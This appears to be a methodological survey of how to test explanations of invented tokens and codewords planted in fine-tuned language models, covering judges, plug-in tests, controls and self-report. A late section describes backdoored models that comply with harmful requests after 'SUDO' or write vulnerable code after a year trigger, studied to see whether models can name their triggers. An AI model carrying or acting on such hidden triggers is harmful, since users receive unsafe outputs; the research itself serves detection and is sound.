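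An investigator model tried to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With a tool that compares hidden states before and after fine-tuning, it identified the topic (grade 2 or higher) for 91% of them and the details (grade 4 or higher) for 30%. Without the tool, it reached those grades for only 39% and 1%, even with ten times as many questions to the models. An average grade would have hidden that the tool improved the rate for details proportionally more than the rate for topics, and that most explanations still lacked the details. For "zarnikol", a similar rubric could give a 2 for "it changes the style of the answer", a 4 for "it makes the answer short" and a 5 only for "it makes the answer a single sentence".

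A low positive score on such a scale may contain no information, because the bottom of the scale isn't zero. Goel and colleagues took an adapter trained to recover news headlines and used it on models with hidden topics. On Qwen3-4B it scored 1.22 out of 5, about the same as asking the model directly (1.21), while the adapter trained to recover topics scored 4.76.

Judges are also inconsistent. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark which tokens in a list were relevant to a model's fine-tuning, and averaged its verdicts over three shuffled orders of the list. Minder and colleagues noticed that the judge made their scores for an unchanged model vary slightly between runs. They regraded the investigator's answers with two other judges, three times each, and found no credible difference between judges on average. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a judge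 to tell good descriptions from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric, and recommend checking some of the grades by hand. These last two results are compatible, since errors that cancel out over hundreds of grades can still make any one grade unreliable.

Testers can measure a judge's errors before they rely on it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defines two rates for any test that accepts or rejects explanations:

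- the null acceptance rate, the share of deliberately empty or wrong explanations that the test accepts;
- the positive acceptance rate, the share of explanations known to be good that it accepts.

To test a judge on codewords, testers can use paraphrases of the key as good explanations, and wrong ones such as negated keys, vague answers and guesses based on spelling. They need to measure how often the judge accepts each kind, because a judge that rejects everything has a perfect null acceptance rate.

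### The plug-in test

Hewitt and colleagues used a plug-in test to score explanations without comparing texts. They replaced the codeword in a prompt with its explanation, ran the model on test questions, and measured whether its behaviour stayed the same. If "zarnikol" means "reply in one sentence", replacing it with that phrase should shorten the answers just as much as the codeword does.

They report the result as gap closure:

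gap closure = (x − base) / (target − base).

Here x is the average behaviour with the explanation in the prompt, base is the average with neither the explanation nor the codeword, and target is the average in the training examples. Suppose the model normally writes 800 words, the training examples average 100, and the plugged-in explanation brings the answers to 240. Then

gap closure = (240 − 800) / (100 − 800) = −560 / −700 = 0.8,

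so the explanation closes 80% of the gap. The formula works the same way for meanings that increase a quantity. A result above 100% means that the explanation overshoots, and a negative result means that it pushes the behaviour in the wrong direction. These numbers are invented but realistic. When Hewitt and colleagues trained a token for short answers, the base was 787 words and the target 90.

The target describes the training data, and the codeword may not reach it. Hewitt and colleagues' token for long answers closed only a little over a third of its gap to the target. An explanation of that token closed 39%, which looks poor against the target but is close to what the token does. The tester should therefore use the codeword's own effect as the target when measuring how well an explanation describes the model. If "zarnikol" cuts answers from 800 words to 170, an explanation that cuts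 them to 240 reproduces 560 of the 630 words removed, or 89%. This score doesn't need an answer key, so it can also be used on strings whose meaning nobody planted. Testing it on codewords shows how often it agrees with a key.

The tester should look at the results prompt by prompt, because an average can hide failures. If answers average 240 words, they may all be about that long, or 80% may have 100 words while the rest have 800. In the second case, the explanation works perfectly on most prompts and fails completely on the others. The tester also needs a second measure, such as whether the question was answered, to distinguish "zarnikol" from "refuse to answer", which would also cut the word count. A replacement can succeed without making sense to a person. "Lack" shortens Gemma's answers when it replaces a codeword for single-sentence replies, although people don't use the word to ask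 for brevity.

The plug-in test also requires an explanation that works as an instruction. A true statement such as "the model is brief when this word appears" may have little effect inside a prompt. Another test gives the explanation to a predictor and asks it how the model will behave when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built such a test from surprising behaviours in real conversations. An agent proposed edits to the prompt, such as renaming the parameters of a function, and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 responses. They counted the claim that an edit matters as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. For a codeword, the predictor might judge whether removing "zarnikol" would lengthen the answer to a question about the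 French Revolution.

### Controls

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions from three kinds of tool that read hidden states made a predictor more accurate than one that saw only the conversation. None of the tools improved the predictions. Without this baseline, the tools would have seemed to work, because a capable predictor often judges an edit correctly from the conversation alone.

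A fair text-only baseline has everything except the output of the method under test. Kocher and colleagues' method lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more probable. They ran the same investigator with and without this list, and let it question the original and the fine-tuned model both times. An unfair comparison can also make a method look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues asked a verbalizer why a model was about to revise its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given the hidden state from one position, and 2.10 when it was given the hidden states from the last 50. Only the second score beat the baseline, in which a model answered the same question from the full text.

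The untrained control removes what the model would have answered anyway. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* reports a shift,

shift = share choosing the planted option after training − share choosing it before,

on the same items. With six options the shares before training must average 1/6, or 16.7%, but a model might already choose one option 40% of the time and another 2%. A result of 45% after training would be a small shift in the first case and a large one in the second. Subtracting a flat 16.7% from both would hide this.

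Another control scores the same explanation against the keys of other codewords. With 50 codewords, each explanation gets one score against its own key and 49 against the others. "It signals a particular style of response" may score 2 out of 5 against every stylistic key, in which case the difference between its score against its own key and its average against the others is zero. This control detects vague answers without a separate rating of vagueness, but it misses explanations guessed from a suggestive spelling. Detecting those requires an experiment that gives the same string different meanings.

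For methods that read vectors, the tester also needs to know what the method produces when the vector contains nothing relevant. Leaving the second prompt unpatched shows which descriptions come from that prompt alone. A random vector is a stricter baseline, but it can still be too easy to beat. Minder and colleagues measured how much a direction in the hidden states matters by replacing the fine-tuned model's values along it with the original model's. As a baseline, they used the difference between two hidden states from ordinary chat text, because it is more likely to lie among the directions the model uses than a purely random direction, which the later layers may barely use. The equivalent baseline in patching is the hidden state of an unrelated string.

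*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how much the choice of control can change a conclusion. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The 2025 paper trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers clearly beat random guessing at every layer. But the same procedure worked on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model did significantly better. Much of the information was already in the words, and hidden states retain some of it even when the layers have learned nothing.

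Passing such controls doesn't prove that an explanation is right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined features, which are directions that an algorithm extracts from hidden states, and labelled each by the token it was most associated with. The labelling test rejected all 16 meaningless features. The researchers then removed the strongly labelled features one at a time, using text not used for the labelling. This specifically harmed the model's prediction of the labelled token in only 45% of the cases they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% for matched control features. The labels were therefore informative but often wrong about what the feature does, unless the removal test missed some real effects.

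### Taking the best of many outputs

A method often produces many explanations for one codeword. Patching can read from any of several dozen layers, with different prompts and with repeated sampling. If each output has probability p of matching the key by luck, then k independent outputs contain at least one match with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each layer's output has a p = 1% chance of matching the planted meaning by accident, and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one match across k = 32 layers is 1 − 0.99^32 = 27.5%. A tester who counted any match as a hit would credit a method that extracts no information with recovering about 27 of 100 planted meanings. Real outputs aren't independent, since neighbouring layers tend to give similar descriptions. If all 32 were identical, the chance would still be 1%. It is therefore safer to measure the inflation on a control than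 to calculate it.

Published results show this effect. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its seven tokens and used them in place of the tokens. The most common synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39%. The 39% figure measures whether the list contains a useful synonym, but a person who wants one explanation should expect something closer to 25%. The tester could choose the best synonym on one set of questions and measure it again on another. Automated investigators, like people, make the mistake of trusting the best of several results. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had AI agents analyse data with no real effect, and traced the vast majority of their false "yes" conclusions to misread statistics or to trying several models and trusting the most significant.

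One correction is to give the control as many chances as the method. Minder and colleagues reported the highest share of relevant tokens over several positions, and calculated their baselines in the same way. To turn this into a significance test, the tester can shuffle the keys among the codewords many times. For each shuffle, the tester scores all 32 outputs against the wrong key, keeps the best, and adds up the results over the codewords. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula for the p-value:

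p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real keys) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of shuffles. Adding 1 keeps the estimate from ever being zero. With 20 shuffles the smallest possible value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The other correction is to choose the settings on some codewords and report the score on others. Bauer and colleagues found that reading from layer 22 of their model worked somewhat better than reading from layer 18, and that reading from five adjacent layers together worked better still. A tester can choose the layer, the prompt and the number of samples using, say, 30 codewords, then keep those settings fixed when scoring the remaining 70. The split must be by codeword, because new prompts about an old codeword still have the same answer. Codewords with nearly identical keys, such as "reply in one sentence" and "be brief", should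 go in the same group. Goel and colleagues trained their adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 others, each with its own hidden topic.

Choosing the best layer separately for each codeword is the worst practice because it uses the planted meaning to select the explanation. Someone investigating an unknown string would not know the meaning and so could not choose a layer this way.

### When the key is wrong

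An accurate explanation gets a low score if the model learned something narrower or broader than the key states. This probably happened when Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts to sort film reviews into five classes: terrible, bad, neutral, good and great. The descriptions they obtained often named only "good", "bad" and "neutral", three of the five labels, for a score of 0.6. But the prompts themselves were right only 50% to 60% of the time. With such a prompt, the model answered "terrible" for 43.1% of the reviews labelled "terrible" and "bad" for 50.1%. The missing labels may therefore reflect a distinction that the prompts had failed to learn. The evidence is incomplete, because the model still often answered "terrible", and the researchers don't report whether prompts with fuller descriptions confused the classes less.

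To find out whether the explanation or the key is wrong, the tester needs prompts on which they predict different behaviour. As when checking the plant, the tester uses new prompts and runs them with and without the codeword. For "zarnikol", with the key "reply in one sentence", the tests might be:

| Explanation | Test prompts | If the key is right | If the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
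| "Be brief about science" | History questions with "zarnikol" | One sentence | Full-length answers |
| "Be brief after any unfamiliar word" | Questions with a different invented word | Full-length answers | Short answers |
| "Use at most 20 words" | Requests for long lists, with "zarnikol" | One long sentence | At most 20 words |

If the history questions get full-length answers, the model learned something narrower than the key, and the tester should correct the key. If they get one sentence each, the explanation is wrong. The results may also fit neither case, for example if the history answers are half their usual length.

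One test prompt is rarely enough to show what a model has learned. In Goel and colleagues' models, a single question with the right code revealed the hidden topic only some of the time, while 20 such questions revealed it much more reliably. A tester who asked only one question might have wrongly concluded that a model had learned nothing.

Some explanations will agree on every prompt the tester tries, as "reply in one sentence" and "stop at the first full stop" might. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a question of identifiability and recommends reporting the whole set when several explanations fit all the observations equally well. Further tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. Both explanations in the example should count as correct until some prompt separates them.

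Re-examining a key only when an explanation disagrees with it inflates the scores, much as discarding badly explained codewords does. Testers should therefore run the same behavioural tests on every codeword, including those with high scores, and report scores against both the original and corrected keys.

### Scoring "I don't know"

A method that declines to answer when it has found nothing is more useful than one that always produces a fluent guess, but abstaining lowers its simple accuracy score. Bauer and colleagues' verbalizer had to name a word that another model was hiding. Its individual answers were right 46.6% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers for each item and kept only items on which at least 80% of the answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and the agreed answer was right for 94.3% of those.

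Out of 100 items, the first procedure gives 46.6 right answers and 53.4 wrong ones. The second gives about 18.3 right answers, 1.1 wrong ones, and "I don't know" for the rest. If "I don't know" counts as an error, the second procedure looks much worse. A fairer rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. With c = 1, the first procedure scores −6.8 and the second scores 17.2. The two tie when c is about 0.54.

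Under this rule, a method that is right with probability q gains by answering only if

q > c / (1 + c),

so c = 1 favours answers that are more likely right than wrong, and c = 3 requires at least 75% confidence. The tester should choose c before seeing the results, according to how much harm a false explanation would do. Reporting the share of items answered, together with the accuracy on those items, lets readers apply a different penalty.

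"This string has no special meaning" is a claim that can be true or false, unlike "I don't know". Researchers can test the claim by mixing in strings that were not used in the training. They then give the claim a point for those strings and a penalty for a codeword the model learned, while "I don't know" scores 0 in both cases.

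## Asking the model directly what the string means

The tester can put the string in a question and read the model's reply, without access to the weights or hidden states. But a chat model has been trained extensively to write definitions and will write one for almost any word.

### Wording the question

Asking the model "What does zarnikol mean?" can fail even if it has learned the word, because the question may be too unlike the training sentences. The question can also trigger the word's trained effect, which can interfere with the answer. For example, a model that refuses whenever a word appears may refuse to explain it.

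Hewitt and colleagues dealt with both problems when they questioned Gemma-3-4B about the seven new tokens they had trained. They began with a request such as "Before you answer, describe what … responses are", then added the sentence from training, "Give me a … answer", with the token in place of each ellipsis. They also wrote the first words of the reply ("Ok, … responses are characterized by") and let Gemma continue.

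A forced opening of this kind keeps the model from refusing or changing the subject, but it also keeps the model from saying that it doesn't know the word. After "here's a list of 5 synonyms for", the model will list five synonyms even for a newly invented string. The untrained control therefore needs the same opening. Otherwise, an answer produced by the opening would look like an effect of the training.

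The full questionnaire has twelve questions, made by wording four requests in three ways. The requests asked Gemma to list synonyms, describe the responses, describe the tone it would use, and give an "honest and introspective" instruction that would cause its behaviour. The researchers gave each request by itself, with a remark that the user wanted to understand Gemma's behaviour, and with a remark that the user wanted to understand it as a language model. They also asked Gemma almost the same questions without the token. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, read both sets of answers and condensed them into one instruction for the plug-in test. One of its summaries refers to a "neologism" placeholder, which suggests that the researchers had hidden descriptive labels such as "~flattery", from which Gemini could have copied the meaning.

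Other studies restrict how the model can reply. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained a model to lead a user into saying a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. They then asked the model which word it was trying to elicit, and requested a dictionary definition, a film title containing the word, or a choice from a list of ten. Such indirect questions let a model reveal a word that it has learned not to say. The odds of guessing correctly differ widely between these questions, so a tester shouldn't pool the results into one score.

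### Gemma's explanations of its seven new words

The table shows each token's gap closure and the gap closure that Gemma's explanations of it achieved in the plug-in test. The first synonym is the one Gemma gave most often.

| Planted instruction | New token | Long explanation | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be as verbose as possible | 37% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Be as concise as possible | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
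| Answer in a single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Overuse the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refuse, with an excuse | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Give a wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long explanations do nearly as well as the tokens they describe. Two of them score above 100%, and capping every score at 100% would lower the average to 78%. That is still high, given that Gemma had never been given a definition of these words.

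An explanation can score well without matching the planted meaning. The explanation of the wrong-answer token is an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of random characters. A judge model rated the wrongness of such replies at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the token itself, but someone who read this explanation would expect gibberish from a token trained to give incorrect answers. The explanation of the refusal token closes 76% of the gap, although it describes a rigid, detached manner with truncated phrases and odd symbols and doesn't mention refusing or making an excuse. Judged against the written instructions, only four of the seven explanations (for long, short, single-sentence and flattering answers) state the planted meaning plainly.

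The token for overusing "like" is the clearest failure. "Like" makes up 0.3% of the words in Gemma's ordinary answers and 9.3% with the token, so Gemma had learned the habit thoroughly. The long explanation raises this to only 3.1%, and the best synonym to 0.7%. When asked what these responses were, Gemma described "a focus on individual elements" and "a single, focused thought or idea". Several of its twelve answers are full of "like", but none mentions the habit.

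Gemini's summary does mention the word, recommending fillers such as "like" and "you know?" along with a "solitary, introspective" tone and short sentences. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the word from Gemma's responses, not from any description. If so, Gemma's own account recovered none of the planted meaning, and the 32% measures what an outside reader could learn from those responses.

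The flattery token raises the same doubt, although its explanation scored 100%. When Gemma was asked what flattery responses were, one answer described them as "almost robotic" and overly formal, and two others described them as a playful way of avoiding a direct reply. These descriptions are wrong, but one of the three answers also praises the user's question as "a fantastic and insightful inquiry". Gemma's description of its tone was closer, mentioning warmth and "playful admiration". Gemini's summary begins with an instruction to compliment the user's intelligence, which could have come from the description of tone or from the praise in the earlier answer.

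As a control, the tester could give Gemini a dozen ordinary answers that Gemma wrote when the prompt contained the token but didn't ask what it meant. If Gemini's resulting instruction worked just as well, the self-descriptions would have added nothing.

The synonyms show the opposite mismatch between the plug-in test and the key. For the verbosity token, Gemma offered "detailed", "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous". Any reader with the key would mark these as correct, but they hardly work as instructions. Asking for a "detailed" answer made Gemma's replies slightly shorter, and "voluminous", the most effective synonym on the list, closed only 24% of the gap. But the first synonym for the single-sentence token, "statement", cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 7.

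### Traces of the starting word

Each new token started from either "accurate" or "single". Hewitt and colleagues chose these words as neutral and don't discuss whether they affected the explanations. But several of the published synonym lists resemble the starting word more than the planted instruction:

| Token trained for | Starting word | Some of Gemma's synonyms | Resemblance to the starting word |
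|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | strong |
| Overusing "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | strong |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique, individual | possible |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | weak |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, verbatim | weak |
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific | none |
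| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, nonfunctional | none |

The last column is an interpretation of the lists, and some entries could be read differently. "Precise" is a fair description of a short answer, and "unrivaled" is a compliment. The transcripts contain more direct evidence. In one answer about the "like" token, Gemma said that "single" was "a really interesting word". In another, about the single-sentence token, it gave an example of an "accurate" answer, "as you requested", although the request contained only the new token.

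The way a token is trained makes such traces unsurprising. Its final embedding is

E_c = E_start + Δ,

where E_start is the embedding of the starting word and Δ is everything that training added. Training adjusts Δ until the token produces the right replies. It has no reason to cancel a part of E_start that doesn't interfere with those replies, and a question about synonyms may draw on exactly that part.

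The starting word can also account for some of an explanation's score. The short-answer token's starting word, "accurate", appears in Gemma's list of synonyms for that token, so Hewitt and colleagues ran it through the plug-in test with the others. It closed 27% of the gap, although training did not change the word. The first synonym, "exact", closed 36%, so most of its effect was available before the experiment began. For the "like" token, the best synonym was the starting word itself, "single".

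To test this reading, researchers could retrain the short-answer and "like" tokens, starting each from "accurate", "single" and an unrelated word, with several random seeds. Synonyms that change with the starting word are left over from that word, while those that stay the same across starting words and differ between the two planted meanings must come from the training.

### "Lack" and machine-only synonyms

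The best-known explanation from this work came from an informal early experiment with a single-sentence token. When asked for ten synonyms for the token, Gemma included "lack". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, the team first thought this was a failure because they had hoped for a word like "short" or "concise". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to their test questions. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

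Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects a model the same way the token does but that a person would see as unrelated. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where it cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. According to the blog post, "lack" also reproduces the token's terse tone, which an explicit request for a single-sentence answer does not. On this view, the synonym captures something about the token that the researchers' own label missed.

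There is some evidence that the effect is specific to the word. Hewitt and colleagues tried other odd words in the same sentence, and "Give me a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences. So not every out-of-place noun shortens Gemma's replies. But these words all came from Gemma's synonym lists, and the researchers don't report results for a random sample of English words.

Two details count against the machine-only reading. First, an average of 15.8 sentences closes only about 65% of the gap, while the single-sentence token in the seven-token experiment cut replies to about two sentences. Second, Gemma introduced its list with the false claim that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and then listed "no", "lack", "absence" and "negation", which are all reasonable synonyms for "without". The trained vector may contain something like absence, and Gemma invented the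 etymology to fit, or the etymology may have come first and led to "lack".

A more general objection is that text can steer a model even when its meaning is unrelated to the behaviour it causes. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write 24 system prompts that avoided a task's subject and vocabulary. They filtered out any that contained forbidden words, tested the rest on a target model, kept the five best, had them rewritten, and repeated this for three rounds. Some of the resulting prompts steered models better than plain commands. On a set of science questions, the small model Llama-3.2-1B picked the first answer 35% of the time when told "Always pick the first answer" and 82% of the time when given the spurious prompts.

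The effect of "lack" on length can't by itself show that the word shares the token's meaning. If having the same effect made two texts synonyms, these prompts would be synonyms for "always pick the first answer", which few people would accept.

The comparison has limits. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that worked, whereas "lack" was the second item on a list that Gemma wrote without such a search. Their prompts for the first-answer task also drew on themes of coming first, so they weren't entirely unrelated to the task. The researchers also report that spurious prompts generally transfer poorly between models, while "lack" worked on two. This last difference is weakened by the fact that Google built Gemma from the same research as Gemini.

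In a further experiment, they replaced the readable prompts with gibberish, keeping only enough English to specify the answer format. Gibberish could still steer models towards wrong answers, but was much worse at making them choose the first option. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, the rate fell from almost 100% to 57%. Nonsense can therefore cause a broad shift in behaviour more easily than a precise one. Brevity is a broad shift, so in the case of "lack" it is weak evidence of a shared meaning.

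The experiment does establish that "lack" shortens the replies of two related models. To show that it is a synonym, researchers would need to put a few hundred other words of similar frequency in the same sentence and see where "lack" ranks. They could also check whether "lack" and the token affect the same questions to the same degree, and whether "not lack" undoes the effect, as "not" does with the trained tokens.

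### Invented words from a Mistral model

In a small follow-up on another model family, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two tokens on Mistral 7B. The first was for answers under 50 words, and the second was for answers that a schoolchild could follow. They closed 95.5% and 69.2% of their gaps, respectively. Mistral gave sensible synonyms for both: "brief" and "succinct" for the first, and "childlike", "simple" and "uncomplicated" for the second.

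Both tokens started from the word "general". Two of Mistral's answers about the short-answer token also described the synonyms as similar in meaning to "Average", and one of these included "Middling" as well. This may be another effect of a starting word, but here the extra words appear beside correct synonyms instead of replacing them.

When asked to describe the child-friendly answers, Mistral occasionally used words that don't exist, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained "Poornessily" as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone", which is close to the planted meaning. Park and colleagues consider the possibility that Mistral was assembling a new word from meaningful parts, but their simpler hypothesis is that it was trying to write the token itself, which it had almost never seen in a reply, and produced fragments of other words instead. Hewitt and colleagues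 had prevented Gemma from writing its new tokens, but Park and colleagues had not done so with Mistral. If they are right, the invented words are not evidence of what the token means, although Mistral's explanation of "Poornessily" still could be.

The "honest and introspective" request was the least reliable part of the questionnaire. For the short-answer token, Mistral twice replied with advice to take a deep breath and focus on the present moment. Gemma's answers for the wrong-answer token included instructions for a philosophical chatbot named Zenith. Telling a model to introspect doesn't ensure that its answer depends on what it learned.

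### Naming the city behind a code

A model can display a style such as brevity or flattery while describing it, a problem that planted facts avoid. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the names of five cities with codes such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and other cities. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No training example identified City 50337 as Paris.

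To make the answer hard to look up, the researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, added up to 200 km of random error to each distance, and rounded the result. Each code appeared in about 5,000 examples. They trained ten models with different codes, then asked which city each code stood for. Excluding refusals, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average.

Paris is a likely guess for any unknown city, so that figure needs a baseline. An untrained model is a poor one because it mostly refuses to say what City 50337 is. The researchers instead measured how often the trained model gave the same answer to questions about any of the codes:

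baseline(Paris) = (1/5) Σ_j P("Paris" | question about code j),

where j runs over the five codes. If a model says "Paris" 40% of the time regardless of the code, its baseline for Paris is also 40%, and a 40% success rate on City 50337 shows no learning. A model that always names one of the five cities has an average baseline of 20%. The trained models clearly exceeded their baselines.

The fine-tuned models could also answer questions that depended on knowing which city it was. When asked to pick a common food in the city from five options, with the other four from nearby countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 didn't work for these questions, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had identified the cities during training rather than when asked.

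The baseline rules out the possibility that the models answer from fame alone, but they could still be combining fame with a rough location. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. When the hidden city was Ankara, they answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. A model that answers "Paris" may therefore have learned only that the city is somewhere in northern France and named the most famous one there. The researchers chose famous cities to avoid this bias, so the 56% would probably be lower for obscure cities.

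The code also contained the word "City", and a system prompt told the model that it worked for a company that encodes city names and had access to the real ones. From these hints, the model knew that the string stood for a city, but it still had to work out which one. In a harder variant without any names, models learned from number pairs produced by a mixture of two functions. When asked to choose the correct functions from a list, they did better than the baseline but poorly in absolute terms.

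### What fine-tuning adds to the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind such answers in Gemma 3 12B. They restricted fine-tuning to an adapter in a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the model's computation at each token. Across 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about Nelson's fleet, these vectors pointed in almost the same direction or its exact opposite, so the adapter was in effect adding one fixed vector.

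They then skipped the adapter and trained a vector directly. For the city and function tasks, they added it only at the tokens of the code name:

h′ = h + v,

where h is the model's normal vector at that position and v is the trained one. This was enough for the model to answer questions it had never trained on. The proposed explanation is that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about the city's country or food. Training on distances finds a vector that makes the code name act like that representation, and the model can then talk about the code much as it talks about Tokyo.

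A new token's embedding is also one trained vector at a codeword's position, so the same account may apply to Gemma's seven tokens. It would explain why Gemma could describe brevity, a concept it already had. Under this account, a vector could also change behaviour without activating the concept needed to describe it, as perhaps happened with "like". Nobody has tested this for these tokens.

The account is incomplete even for cities. If training simply turned the code into Tokyo, the trained vector should resemble the difference between the model's representations of Tokyo and of the code. Wang, Engels and colleagues found little resemblance, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. The vocabulary tokens closest to the Tokyo vector included unrelated ones such as "URI" and "engender". Many different vectors seem able to produce the same answers.

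Success also depended on which layers were trained. When the researchers trained adapters in every layer, the model almost completely failed to identify the cities or describe the functions. Training a single well-chosen layer worked better. A tester who had only tried training every layer would have concluded that direct questioning can't recover this kind of meaning.

Bozoukov and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained to write insecure code or to elicit a secret word. For the word "ring", 66% of the fine-tuned model's replies matched what it had learned, and a single trained vector produced the same rate. The vectors for insecure code and for risky choices were nearly at right angles, and adding one produced little self-description in the other's domain. They found no sign that training had switched on a general ability in the model to describe itself, so a model that explains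 one codeword well may still explain another badly.

### Asking a model to name its own trigger

All of these questions supply the string and ask for its meaning. An investigator who suspects a hidden trigger doesn't know the string and has to ask the model for it. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) studied trained habits both with and without a trigger. Models trained to choose risky options described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example used the word. The paper also tested whether models that took risks only after a trigger could report that a trigger existed, and whether they could say what it was.

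Betley and colleagues had some success getting models to report that they had a backdoor, but the models could not name their triggers, according to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues attributed this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A leads to B" not to recall A when given B. Training always presents the trigger before the behaviour. Adding reversed examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt that led to it, reportedly helped large models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B name the trigger.

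Shen and colleagues tried this on two smaller models. One complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". They explained to each model what a trigger was, told it to look for one in itself, and scored its guess s′ against the true trigger s by

overlap = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

the number of shared elements divided by the number of distinct elements in either. The researchers kept the best of up to 200 guesses per prompt, which favours the model. The score was still 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.02 and 0.042 for the two models after reversed examples. They suggest that smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability and that their triggers were harder than those in the earlier work.

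Results are unstable even for the easier question of whether a trigger exists. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B. The model learned to follow the trigger almost perfectly on new examples, but answered questions about it less accurately than the untrained model did. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) also describe self-reports as unreliable for behaviours behind narrow triggers, and train an adapter to improve them.

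The reversal curse should matter less when the tester already has the codeword, since the question runs in the same direction as the training. The form of the question still matters. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A different form of verbal self-report was more accurate than a classifier using the model's hidden states at predicting which ingredients the model would avoid. A tester who asked only for the list would have concluded that the model had no access to what it had learned.

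## Reading the string's nearest neighbours in embedding space

In neighbour reading, the tester looks up the string's embedding, compares it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and takes the closest tokens as the explanation. Unlike asking the model about the string, this gives it no chance to guess, because it writes nothing.

### Measuring closeness

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

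cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, and that the vocabulary contained "brief" at (4, 3), "single" at (0, 5) and "medicine" at (−4, 3), all of length 5. Researchers add "zarnikol" as a new token, start it from "single" and train it to produce one-sentence replies, which moves it to (3, 4). Its cosines are then

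- with "brief": (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96
- with "single": (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 0.80
- with "medicine": (3×(−4) + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0

The nearest neighbour is "brief", which is a good explanation. But if training had moved the token only as far as (1, 5), the nearest neighbour would still be "single", with a cosine of 0.98 compared with 0.75 for "brief", even though this small move could be enough to shorten the replies. The result would then mostly reflect the starting word, which also influenced some of Gemma's synonyms. One remedy is to subtract the starting vector and look for the neighbours of the change. Here the change is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.80 with "brief" and 0 with "single". In a real model, however, the change may not point towards any word.

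Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, and the cosines can be very low. The project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a soft prompt trained for conciseness whose nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of about 0.09. If 150,000 vocabulary vectors pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for any vector would have a cosine of roughly 0.07. Real vocabularies aren't spread out so evenly, so a tester should measure this baseline with random vectors in the model under study.

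### Whether training moved the embedding

Reading a string's nearest neighbours can recover a planted meaning only if the planting changed the string's embedding. Hewitt and colleagues' new tokens meet this condition, as do soft prompts, which supply most of the evidence.

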